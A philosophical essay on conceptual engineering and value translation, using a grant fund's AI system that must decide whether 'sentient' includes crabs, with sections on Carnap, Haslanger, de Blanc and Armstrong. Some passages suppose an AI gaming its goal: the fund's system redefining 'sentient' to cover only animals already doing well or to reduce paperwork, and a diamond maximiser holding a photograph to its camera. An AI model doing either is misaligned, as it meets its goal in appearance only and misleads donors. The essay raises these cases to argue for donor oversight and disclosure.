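Even if Lee is right, the crabs may gain by it. His view makes consciousness no more important than its neighbouring properties, which also makes those properties no less important than consciousness. If "sentient" refers to B, and A is no less important than B, then the fact that the word doesn't apply to the crabs is no reason to exclude them from the grant. Lee adds that once we know everything about how a lobster functions, learning whether it is conscious may tell us nothing more of importance. Derek Parfit took this view of some questions about personal survival, such as whether someone who steps into a teletransporter is the person who steps out. But he found it incredible that whether a creature was in great pain could be a merely verbal question, and many donors would agree with him.

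Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, also starts from an abundance of similar properties, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers a theory on which being conscious of a colour means being in a brain state that the colour normally causes and that can give rise to beliefs. Every object on Mary's planet contains a smaller one, with red inside black, reddish-orange inside grey, and green inside white. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so changing one changes the other. When Mary looks at a black rock, her brain responds to the black surface and, one causal step further back, to the red interior. She sees only the black, so the theory has to identify consciousness with her causal relation to the black rather than her nearly identical relation to the red.

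When Mary sees black, grey and white things side by side, she has a reason to believe that black is more like grey than white. Pautz asks whether her relation to the hidden colours also gives her a reason to believe that red is more like orange than green. If it does, she has evidence about colours she has never seen, which is absurd. If it doesn't, two almost identical relations differ completely in what they justify. Pautz rules this out with a "small difference principle", on which properties that are nearly identical must have similar significance. It would be bizarre to say that you have a reason to want one degree of pain to stop but no reason at all to want the next degree to stop. Since consciousness clearly does give us reasons, he concludes that the reductive theory is false and that consciousness can't be analysed in physical terms. (He thinks this is still compatible with a form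 of materialism.)

The small difference principle has less force in the grant case. A drive to end injury is quite different from monitoring one's own sensations, so a donor could value one far more than the other without drawing an arbitrary line. She would find it harder to justify a line between two versions of B, such as one in mammals and a slightly different one in birds.

### Kammerer's challenge to felt suffering

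Peter Carruthers calls sentience a "magic bullet" because people expect it to settle by itself which creatures have a special moral status. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer says people also treat it as a black box, because they agree on how it affects a creature's moral status but disagree about what it is. He compares it to the will of God, which people agreed they had to obey but disagreed about what it was and who could know it.

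Kammerer assumes that materialism is true and sees two possibilities. One is that felt experience doesn't exist, as illusionists hold, in which case it can't make anything good or bad. The other is that it exists but differs from how it seems when we introspect. That is also a problem, because our confidence that pain is bad comes from introspection, where its badness seems obvious, rather than from a moral theory. Kammerer argues that if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters.

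He thinks animal ethics can survive without sentience, though it would have to change, and he doesn't conclude that people may treat animals as they like. He also warns against looking for some other property to divide creatures into two classes.

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer explains that how much an illusionist loses depends on which of two claims she accepts. The weaker claim is that some felt experiences are good or bad in themselves, or would be if they existed. The stronger claim adds that nothing else is. An illusionist who accepts only the weaker claim can still say that a broken leg is bad for some other reason. If she accepts the stronger one, she has to conclude that nothing has ever been good or bad in itself. She can also reject both, but then she has to explain why the weaker one seems so obvious. Andrew Lee (2025), in *Consciousness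 Makes Things Matter*, argues that phenomenal consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go well or badly. If Lee and the illusionist are both right, there are no welfare subjects, and the fund has nobody to help.

*Defending Sentientism* replies that illusionists such as Frankish and Daniel Dennett accept that creatures suffer but deny that suffering is what people usually take it to be. Their view is therefore a problem only for those who tie moral status to felt qualities in a narrow, philosophical sense.

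Leonard Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, answers Kammerer more directly by arguing that physicalism gives us no reason to expect introspection to be unreliable about the value of experience, even if it is wrong about other things. This is plausible. Someone who believes that a worm is gnawing at her tooth is wrong about the cause of her pain, but she is surely right that she would be better off without it. Dung also answers the separate argument that sentience can't determine moral status because, if it is physical, some creatures will neither clearly have it nor clearly lack it. He thinks that physicalists need to accept only moderate indeterminacy of this kind, and that moral status can be indeterminate to that degree.

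*Sentientism Still Under Threat* (Kammerer 2024) replies that Dung's defence fails and that the same dispute could arise over "quasi-phenomenal" states, the physical states that illusionists think we mistake for felt experiences. An illusionist who moves her concern from felt pain to quasi-phenomenal pain has rescued her value in Yudkowsky's sense, but she still needs a reason to think that these states matter more than others like them. Dung's reply about introspection gives her some reason in the human case but much less in the case of crabs, because no human has ever introspected A without B.

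### Whether people have a method

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that people know how to translate their values when their model of the world changes. The post describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains coins, furniture and people, and its goal is defined in terms of them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, which contains no coins for the goal to apply to, and the robot crashes.

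Learning physics doesn't leave people unable to apply their values, but Dai thinks this is because they never fully replace their everyday picture of the world with the physical one. In everyday thinking, they still treat themselves, other people and lifeless matter as basic, and pain as something like a tag attached to a person. They use physics only for certain predictions, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai doubts that this approach could work in a future where minds run as countless copies or merge into groups.

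Wei Dai is also less confident than Yudkowsky that everything will come out normal. People dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would want a principled way to translate their values. But their world models evolved haphazardly, and no translation may be principled enough to satisfy them. One commenter answered that the problem probably has too many solutions rather than too few. Both could be right about the grant case, where A, B and the pair are all available and nobody has yet found a principled way to choose among them.

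Losing one's faith in God is the usual human example, and it seems to Dai a mild crisis at most, because the former believer's world still contains the same people and objects. But as another commenter pointed out, a person who thought God's displeasure worse than any other evil would find that the things she used to ignore were now all she had to care about. A third commenter thought it much harder to learn that something one values isn't real than to learn that it isn't fundamental. If so, people's ability to accept that warmth isn't fundamental is limited evidence that they could cope with learning that "sentience" refers to nothing real.

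### The fund after an emptying

Suppose scientists show that A and B account for everything animals do when they are hurt, and that nothing in any animal has the felt quality the donors had in mind. A system that applied its instructions strictly would find no suffering of sentient animals. It would score the hen and crab projects at zero, the same as a project to repaint the office. The system would have become Yudkowsky's indifferent agent without any error in reasoning.

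Few donors would want that. Whether the system can rewind depends on where the donor's idea of a felt quality came from. A small child who can't bear to see a dog limp has no view about whether pain has an indescribable quality. If the donor picked up that idea later, it resembles caloric, and the system can go back to her earlier concern for a hurt animal. That concern would most naturally be about what is wrong with the dog, which is driven to end its injury but can't. This points to A, and the crabs would get the grant.

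But if the impression of a felt quality comes from introspection, as illusionists think, the donor resembles the aliens with their Hive Queen and has no earlier state to return to. The system would have to look for the closest real thing, perhaps whatever gives an animal the impression that its injury feels awful. An animal presumably can't have that impression unless it monitors its own sensations, which suggests B and the hens. This result is a little odd, because the hens would be preferred for having an illusion that the crabs lack. A defender could answer that this illusion is what makes a broken leg terrible for the animal. That may be true, but the evidence for it is again introspective.

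The fund might instead focus on frustrated preferences. Kammerer reports that Marian Dawkins has suggested basing animal ethics, for now, on matters less disputed than sentience, notably whether animals get what they want. A crab with A wants its injury to end, at least in a thin sense, so it would count. So would a hen that wants to dust-bathe but has no room, which takes the fund well beyond the suffering its donors wrote about. It is also unclear what counts as having a preference, since a chess program wants to win in an equally thin sense. And people's desires may seem important to them partly because of how those desires feel, in which case an argument that discredits introspection about pain also discredits introspection about desire.

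If Kammerer is right that we shouldn't look for a new property to divide animals into two classes, the fund needn't choose a single heir. It could count both mechanisms and give each a weight. Say that healing an injury is worth *a* because of mechanism A, and a further *b* in an animal that also has B. Helping a hen is then worth *a* + *b* and helping a crab is worth *a*. If the crab project reaches *n* times as many animals, it does more good when

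*na* > *a* + *b*

which is the same as *b* < (*n* − 1)*a*. With fifty times as many crabs, the hens win only if B contributes more than 49 times as much as A. With five times as many, B has to contribute more than four times as much. The donor doesn't need exact weights to use this, because a rough idea of how much more B matters to her may be enough. But she might also think that an injury is no misfortune to an animal that can't notice it. She would then set *a* at zero for crabs, and the hens would win however many crabs the other project could reach.

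## Choosing a better concept on purpose

A donor who gives A and B separate weights is no longer asking what "sentient" meant, but replacing it with something that suits her aims better. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means assessing a concept and deliberately changing or replacing it so that it serves its purpose better. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, give the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on important targets are always acts of war. She could be describing our concept of war, or war itself, but she could also be proposing a concept of war that we ought to have, whatever the present one covers. The fund's system would study the donors' concept under the description reading and sentience itself under the example reading, while conceptual engineering would have it look for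 a concept worth using.

### From Carnap's explication to Haslanger's question

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, in which someone replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. She first has to say which uses of the old concept she wants to keep. Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth for sentences and left "true friend" alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, Carnap judged the new concept by four standards, all of them matters of degree:

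- *Similarity:* it should preserve the intended uses of the old concept, though it needn't cover exactly the same things.
- *Exactness:* it should have clear rules, ideally within a precise system of concepts.
- *Fruitfulness:* it should be useful in theories, for example in stating general laws.
- *Simplicity:* if two concepts do equally well otherwise, the simpler one is better.

The standards can conflict. When biologists took whales out of the fish, their concept became less similar to the everyday one and more fruitful.

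One of Carnap's own explications ended in a split. Scientists often remark that some evidence confirms a hypothesis. Carnap noticed that they could mean either of two things. Write P(*H*) for the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence *E* came in, and P(*H* | *E*) for its probability given the evidence. Then the evidence confirms the hypothesis

- *absolutely* if P(*H* | *E*) > *t*, where *t* is some high threshold such as 0.9;
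- *incrementally* if P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*).

Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap avoided this result by pointing out that some of the assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1% to 10%, for example, confirms it incrementally but not absolutely. Carnap didn't have to decide which of the two was really confirmation. On his view that question has no answer, because an explication can be more or less useful but not correct.

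Carnap's standards don't help the fund much in choosing between "has A" and "has B". Both are exact and fairly simple, and both agree with the donors about dogs and daisies. The remaining standard is fruitfulness, by which Carnap mainly meant usefulness in science and philosophy, and a boundary that is useful there may not suit the donors' purposes.

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, widens the range of purposes. She asks what we want a concept for, and which concept would best serve our legitimate purposes. Philosophers now call this attempt to improve a concept ameliorative analysis. She wanted concepts of gender and race that would help people fight injustice, so she defined gender by social position rather than anatomy. She didn't claim to have found what people had meant all along, and she allowed that someone with other concerns might need other definitions. On this approach,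 she writes, "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is". Facts about the world don't settle what the fund should mean by "sentient" either, but the donors can say what they wanted the word to do.

### Pluto and the crabs

Astronomers deliberately redefined "planet" in August 2006, when members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted on a definition in Prague. Under the definition they adopted, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight bodies qualify. Pluto fails the last condition, and a separate IAU resolution made it the prototype of a new category of distant objects.

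The vote could easily have gone the other way. Schilling reports in *Planets and Dwarf Planets* that a draft definition published eight days earlier would have classified Pluto, the asteroid Ceres, an icy body then known as 2003 UB313, and even Pluto's largest moon as planets. Nobody learned anything about Pluto in those eight days that would explain the change, because the astronomers already had the facts and were choosing where to draw the boundary of the category.

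Redefining "planet" had little effect on Pluto. In a note for teachers, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), an association of planetary scientists, noted that Pluto was still orbiting the Sun and that the New Horizons spacecraft would still visit it in 2015. If the fund redefines "sentient" to require B, the crabs will also keep all their properties, but they will lose the grant. They also can't object to the new definition, as many astronomers did when "planet" was redefined.

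This makes a value concept harder to redesign, because the engineer has to consider what follows from applying the word as well as what the word applies to. Koch and colleagues report an argument by Sigurd Jorem and Guido Löhr that no boundary is better or worse than another in itself. Whether "dog" covers chihuahuas is neither good nor bad until something depends on it. In the fund's instruction, being sentient makes an animal eligible for money. The donors could therefore change the boundary of the word, or they could keep a wide boundary and change how much money an animal inside it can expect. (The same choice comes up when people ask whether a robot can be a colleague. Somebody who says yes still has to say whether it can apply for promotion.)

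### Whether a new concept changes the subject

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", which leaves the problem stated with the old concept unsolved. In the fund's case, a donor asks how much suffering of sentient animals her money has prevented, and the system answers with a figure for animals that have A. The figure may be accurate, but it doesn't obviously answer her question.

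Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost when a more exact language makes one of them disappear. That is a reasonable answer about confirmation but a poor one for the donor, because her wish to help injured animals was not a confusion, even though her word for them was a poor choice.

Herman Cappelen answers in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a topic is coarser than a word's extension, the exact set of things the word applies to. If you and I both call a theory interesting, we have said the same thing about it, even if you are comparing it with other theories in physics and I am comparing it with everything I read last week. Similarly, people can keep discussing marriage or freedom while the extensions of those words change.

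Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, accepts that topics can survive such changes but denies that Cappelen has explained how. In Cappelen's examples, the old and new extensions overlap a good deal. When extensions don't overlap, as when one speaker calls five-year-olds tall and another calls basketball players tall, we say the topics differ. Yet scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now hold that they are divisible. The old and new extensions have no members in common, but we still think scientists have been discussing atoms throughout. Sawyer concludes that something other than the extension must hold the topic fixed. She thinks it is the concept, which is tied to a real property, while the meaning of the word depends on how a community uses it. On her view, reformers are arguing that the community has misunderstood the property.

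Sawyer's criticism seems right about atoms, but the grant case doesn't depend on it. Hens, dogs and people are sentient on every proposal, so the proposed concepts overlap a lot, and Cappelen can say that the topic stays the same. But he can say this equally of a concept that includes crabs and one that excludes them. Sawyer's account needs a single property for the concept to be tied to, but the scientists found two.

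Others look for continuity in what a concept does. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2019) gives the example of the metre. Since 1798 people have fixed its length in at least six ways, some of which altered it very slightly. People kept the concept because each new standard served the same purpose, measurement, more reliably. She suggests that marriage may be a similar case. When the word came to include same-sex couples, it kept its role in how people organise intimacy and the care of children, so on her view it can count as the same concept applied to more couples.

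Cappelen objects that words have no such functions, or have far too many. We use "salmon" to talk about salmon, but we can also use it to do countless other things. Haslanger reports Amie Thomasson's reply that not every use of a thing is its function, since a screwdriver doesn't become a can opener because someone once opened a paint tin with it. Haslanger holds that a thing has a function only relative to a system. For example, bees function as pollinators in growing corn and as producers in making honey. Which system we consider depends on what we want to explain or repair.

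That leaves some room to pick whichever function gives the answer one wants. This is a serious worry for a word like "freedom", which has been in use for centuries. It is less serious for the fund, because the donors put "sentient" into one instruction for a purpose, and the system only has to work out what purpose the word served there. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, also offers a test that suits this case. She notes that a discovery can show that a concept could never do what people used it for. In that situation, a replacement succeeds if it does the job the old concept could not.

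### Arguing about crabs by arguing about a word

Two donors who know everything about A and B may still disagree. One says, "Crabs are sentient," and the other says, "No, they aren't." David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who discussed the quarrel over the racehorse, call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker argues for a way of using "sentient" by using it that way, without having to talk about the word itself.

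The definition of "torture" may determine whether anyone stops what an interrogator is doing. The United Nations definition covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. A definition from the US Department of Justice required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to a major bodily function. Lawyers who agree on exactly what an interrogator did can therefore still dispute whether it was torture.

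If the donors' dispute is a negotiation, the system could ask them to stop using the word for a while, a test that David Chalmers recommends for disputes like this. If they then agree about who should get the money, only the word divided them, but if they keep arguing about the crabs, the system has found out what they disagree about. It shouldn't try to end the dispute by giving another lecture on crab anatomy or telling them that they are merely using a word differently.

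A common objection is that people in such arguments think they are arguing about crabs, and would deny that they are arguing about how to use a word. Sawyer's account fits this, since on her view one side could be right about sentience. Her account seems better for many disputes, including those about whether a husband can rape his wife, where people who said no were wrong about more than a word. In the grant case, however, the only fact about crabs that may still be in dispute is whether A alone produces feeling. If the donors would disagree whatever the answer, they are at least partly negotiating how to use the word.

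### Redesigning "sentience" for the fund

Developers of AI systems already redesign value concepts whenever they choose a number to measure one. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses a bank whose system approves loans. The bank might call the system fair if it approves men and women at the same rate, or if it is equally unlikely to give either group loans they can't repay. It usually can't achieve both. Simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that equal approval rates can hurt a disadvantaged group, because more of its members get loans they default on. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend first asking why the concept is worth having, then choosing the interpretation that best serves that purpose in the setting, and only then deciding what to measure.

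The fund used the word "sentient" for three purposes. The first was to identify which animals can be harmed, so that nobody spent money on objects that can't be, such as clocks. The second was to guide donors' sympathy, so that they felt it for a silent rabbit but not for a whimpering toy. The third was to limit costs, since the fund would pay for nothing that didn't count as sentient.

| Job | "Has A" | "Has B" |
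|---|---|---|
| Marking who can be harmed | Includes every animal that is driven to end an injury, at the risk of including some that feel nothing | Leaves out crabs, which is a serious error if A alone makes an injury bad |
| Guiding sympathy | Harder to use, because a donor can't easily imagine A without B | Easier to use, because she can imagine noticing a pain |
| Limiting cost | Weak, since it admits very numerous animals | Strong, since it admits only mammals and birds |

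A donor who thinks overlooking a victim is worse than wasting money will prefer A for the first job. B is better at the other two, though it limits cost partly by ignoring animals that may need help. No single candidate does all three jobs, which is a reason to consider two narrower concepts. We can call an animal *injury-averse* if it has A and *pain-aware* if it has B.

People can split any concept, but a useful split follows a regularity in the world and gives each part its own function. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine a pointless one, which divides justice into "a-justice", for procedures whose names begin with the letters A to M, and "b-justice" for the rest. Splitting responsibility for a car crash into causal and moral responsibility is useful, because an engineer wants to know what failed and a court wants to know whom to blame. A and B pass this test unless A alone produces feeling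 and the donor cares only about feeling. In that case B would have no function of its own, and one concept would be enough.

An example with invented prices shows what the second concept adds. Suppose a $10,000 grant could help either 1,000 hens at $10 each or 50,000 crabs at 20 cents each. The donor states the most she would pay to help one hen and one crab. Multiplying each amount by the number of animals helped gives the project's value to her, and she funds the more valuable project if it is worth at least $10,000 to her.

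| Concept and limit per animal | Hens | Crabs | Grant goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, "has A": $12 | $12,000 | $600,000 | Crabs |
| One concept, "has A": 50 cents | $500 | $25,000 | Crabs |
| One concept, "has B": $12 | $12,000 | Not eligible | Hens |
| Two concepts: $12 if pain-aware, 50 cents if only injury-averse | $12,000 | $25,000 | Crabs |
| Two concepts: $12 if pain-aware, 22 cents if only injury-averse | $12,000 | $11,000 | Hens |

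With one concept and one limit, the donor has to value a crab as highly as a hen or not at all. If she lowers the limit to what she would pay for a crab, the hen project is no longer worth its cost. Two concepts let her say that crabs count but less than hens, which is probably what she thinks. A single concept with degrees could produce the same figures, but it would imply that hens just have more of what crabs have, when they also have something crabs lack.

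The disadvantage of using two concepts is that the lesser one may become a way to exclude whatever it covers. According to Schilling, the majority in Prague explicitly intended that a "dwarf planet" should not be a planet. "Injury-averse" could likewise become the fund's polite term for animals it doesn't help. Haslanger thinks that if people had recognised only "life partnerships" for same-sex couples, rather than marriages, the struggle for equal rights would at best have taken longer. So there is a case for calling both groups sentient and using the narrower terms only to set the limits. I wouldn't expect every donor to accept this, since one who sets the crab limit at zero would be calling crabs sentient for no purpose.

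### Who may change the concept

The fund's system is well suited to most of this work because it can draw on the biology and check a proposed definition against thousands of cases in an afternoon. But if it is allowed to change what "sentient" means, it could meet its goal without helping any animal, by redefining the word to cover only animals that are already doing well. Even without any dishonesty, it could also favor definitions that mean less paperwork for the hen project.

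The user has the strongest claim to the discretion that Nichols's view allows, because the instruction expresses her values and the money being spent is hers. But she may know little about crabs, the system that informs her can also influence her, and the crabs have no say in her decision.

A developer could write one definition for every fund that uses its system, and test it properly. The funds would then all mean the same thing by "sentient", so their results would be comparable. But these donors never asked the developer to choose their values, and a company may prefer definitions that make its product look effective. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a similar habit in environmental reporting, where firms disclose the measures on which they do well.

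The wider public has a claim to a say when a definition affects people or animals beyond one fund. A vote gives a definition some authority, but it doesn't end the argument. When the International Astronomical Union voted on the definition of "planet", its president, Ron Ekers, described its rules for proposing resolutions as "an open democratic process" (IAU, 2006), yet some planetary scientists objected to how the resolutions were drafted and how the vote went. A public vote on "sentient" would be even slower. It makes sense for the law to set a minimum, such as a ban on cruelty to crabs, but a private fund can reasonably help animals that most voters don't care about.

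A sensible arrangement would let the system propose a new concept and the donor decide whether to adopt it. She could then reject a definition that merely suited the system, and if she made a mistake, it would be clear who had made it and when. But donors die or stop answering letters, and injured animals suffer during the delay. A busy donor may also approve whatever the system proposes, in which case her consent adds little.

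A deeper objection is that the system can't avoid adopting meanings, because it interprets the instruction every time it acts. Haslanger admits that it isn't clear when someone stops explaining a concept and starts revising it. A workable rule could instead depend on how much a change affects. If the system settles whether a hen with a very mild injury counts, it is interpreting. If a change would make a whole group of animals eligible or ineligible, the system should refer it to the donor, whatever the system calls the change. This rule would cover the case of the crabs, but it would miss a long series of small changes unless someone tracked their combined effect.

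There are good reasons to tell the donor about the change, whoever makes it. Haslanger says that such changes "should be acknowledged as such". Suppose the fund helped 1,000 sentient animals last year and reports 50,000 this year. Without a note about the definition, the donor will think the fund has become fifty times more effective, even though the new figure also includes crabs. An accurate note would say that the fund used to leave open whether "sentient" required B, and that from this year the word doesn't require B. "Scientists have discovered that crabs are sentient" would be false in the grant case, and "crabs have become sentient" would be absurd.

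Some donors will find this pedantic, and a few may stop giving. A campaigner might add that the old word moves people because they don't stop to ask what it covers. For the same reason, silence would mislead a donor, who would be giving out of a concern she had formed for dogs. Mark Pinder's work on local redefinitions gives another reason to tell donors. Cappelen doubts that anyone can control what a word means in a whole language. Pinder's example, as Koch and colleagues present it, is a football pundit who announces that she will call a certain type of devoted fan a "statistician". She doesn't need to change English for this to work, as long as her audience understands how she is using the word. The fund can redefine "sentient" for its own purposes just as easily, but only among people it has told.

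## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Donors can discuss what they mean by a word, but an AI system's goal may be a formula that scores each state of its world model. When the system adopts a better model, the formula still refers to the old model's states, so it can't score the new model's states until somebody translates it. Alignment researchers have looked for a general method of translation. For the fund, that method would have to turn a score for "sentient" into scores for A and B.

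### The diamond maximiser

The usual example is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

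Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the count is zero in every possible future, and the agent has no reason to prefer a mountain of diamond to an empty field. For an agent that could only consider universes made of basic atoms, the best remaining explanation would be that a vast computer, itself made of basic atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer.

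Any chemist could tell the agent to count a nucleus with six protons as carbon. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding the objects of an old goal in a new model. Writing a procedure that gets the right answer without the chemist is much harder. Even the chemist's answer leaves open whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, which make it heavier. The programmers never decided this because they had never heard of neutrons, just as the donors had never heard of A and B.

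If the goal is defined by what the agent's sensors register, the agent could succeed by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera. This definition might otherwise seem safer, because new physics doesn't change the list of possible readings.

### De Blanc's map between models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects goals about sensor readings because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. He proposes translating the goal through a probabilistic map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. If *U* is the old score, a new state *s* gets the average

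*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over the old states *o*.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what the states are called. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should pair their states nearly one to one. To find φ, he also uses a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) With these maps, each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, we translate the present state into old terms with φ, use the old model to predict the result, and translate that back with ψ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

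He measures any mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

This is zero when the two are the same, and it becomes large when *q* gives a low probability to something that *p* makes likely. Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be tables of how action *x* changes the state in the old and new models, and let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be tables of what the sensors register in each state. The best maps minimise

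Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

The first two terms check how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two check the reverse.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best φ from ten runs was:

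| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New score** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new position translates into the old positions. The ends of the two corridors match because the agent can see when it is at an end. The new middle position has no single counterpart, so φ divides it about equally between the two old middle positions. Only old position 4 had a score of 1, so only new position 5 gets a score of 1. The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

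The maps are much less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent stands at new position 3 and steps right. According to φ, it started from old position 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so the old model predicts that it will reach old position 3 or 4. When ψ translates this prediction back, new position 4, where the agent really ends up, gets a probability of only 0.36, and the right-hand end gets about 0.5. This error doesn't matter for a goal at the end of the corridor. But if the goal had been to stand at old position 2, new position 2 would score 1 and new position 3 about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that new position 3 should score half as much.

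The corridor example is a revision, because the corridor still exists but is longer than the agent thought. Matching the structure of the old and new models suits revisions, since most of the old model's predictions remain true. For example, if scientists found that sentience was a single capacity but wasn't always obvious to the creature that had it, the system could still identify it by its causes and effects.

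When a concept splits, the method also produces a number, but the number doesn't depend on which half matters. Suppose the old model sorts things into sentient and not sentient, and the new one sorts them into those with mechanisms A and B, those with only A, and those with neither. Crabs have only A, and the system has to choose the probability *p* that a crab corresponds to "sentient". Imagine a test of whether something guards a wound, which sentient things pass 90% of the time and other things 10% of the time. Crabs pass it 90% of the time, so if the two models only have to match on this test, the best *p* is 1. On a similar test of whether something attends to its sensations, crabs pass only 10% of the time, so the best *p* is 0. If the models have to match on both tests, and the results are independent, the best *p* is 0.5. The value the system places on a crab would therefore depend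 on which tests the scientists happened to run.

This follows from using structure alone. A donor who cares about A for its own sake and one who cares about B can have the same model of animals, so comparing their models cannot distinguish them. De Blanc offered the method only as a first attempt, for models with a finite number of states, and noted that it would be too slow for large ones.

### Armstrong's account of splintering

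Stuart Armstrong's idea of model splintering starts from the point at which de Blanc's method falls silent. Instead of producing one translation, it checks whether several are equally good. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model has three parts:

- *Features (F):* whatever the model can describe, such as temperature or having mechanism A.
- *Environments (E):* the situations the model covers.
- *Probabilities (Q):* how likely some features are, given others.

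The ideal gas law is a model that relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas under ordinary conditions. A *refinement* is a new model that covers at least the same situations and is at least as good, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. It comes with a map, *q*, from new situations back to old ones. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for the volume of the molecules, which varies from gas to gas. It splits one situation in the old model, a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure, into several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen.

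Let *R* be a reward, a score that the system tries to maximise, defined on the old model. A *refactoring* is a reward *R*\* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

for every new situation *e* with an old counterpart. A *natural* refactoring is one that is also simple to state. The refinement splinters the reward if there isn't exactly one natural refactoring. Usually this is because several of them agree on all the old situations and disagree on new ones. Adding features needn't have this effect. If biologists had found that everything with A also had B, and vice versa, the fund's system would have learned something about animals without having to change what it did.

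In the grant case, the old situations contain people, dogs, hens and stones. Let *A* be 1 for something with mechanism A and 0 otherwise, and define *B* in the same way. On all the old situations *A* and *B* are equal, so every reward of the form

*R* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

fits them perfectly. A dog scores *w* + (1 − *w*), which is 1 whatever *w* is, and a stone scores 0. A crab scores *w*. If the crab project reaches *n* times as many animals as the hen project, it wins when *nw* is greater than 1.

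| *w* (the worth of a crab, if a hen is worth 1) | Crab project reaches 5 times as many | Crab project reaches 50 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crabs | Crabs |
| 0.5 | Crabs | Crabs |
| 0.1 | Hens | Crabs |
| 0.01 | Hens | Hens |
| 0 | Hens | Hens |
| −1 | Hens | Hens |

The last row is the reward 2*B* − *A*. It fits every dog and every stone as well as the other rewards do, but it makes helping a crab worse than doing nothing. Most people would dismiss it as contrived, and the definition includes the word "natural" to exclude such rewards. Armstrong admits that the definition relies on vague terms like "natural". The vagueness matters less here than it did when naturalness was the test for choosing between *A* and *B*, because now the test only has to show that both are reasonable. The system can then become cautious or ask somebody, as Armstrong recommends.

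The weights *a* and *b* that a donor might give to the two mechanisms are equivalent to *w*, which equals *a*/(*a* + *b*). She could state *w* if asked.

Armstrong also warns that a series of small, natural changes can hide a splintering. Suppose scientists had discovered A ten years before B. When the system first encountered crabs, its model would have included only A, and the one natural way to extend its reward would have been to count whatever has A. By the time B was discovered, the reward would already have been defined as a count of A, so the system would have noticed no ambiguity. If it had gone directly from the original examples to the final model, it would have found that A and B fit equally well. The system should therefore compare each new model with the examples it originally learned from, as well as with the previous model, so that the crabs' grant doesn't depend on whether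 A or B was discovered first.

A system can also make mistakes without changing its model. A program trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs may misclassify a white cat, even though it already had the features to describe one. The remedy is more varied examples or a warning that the case is unfamiliar. The grant case involves both an unfamiliar case and a change of model, since the system encounters crabs and acquires new features to describe them.

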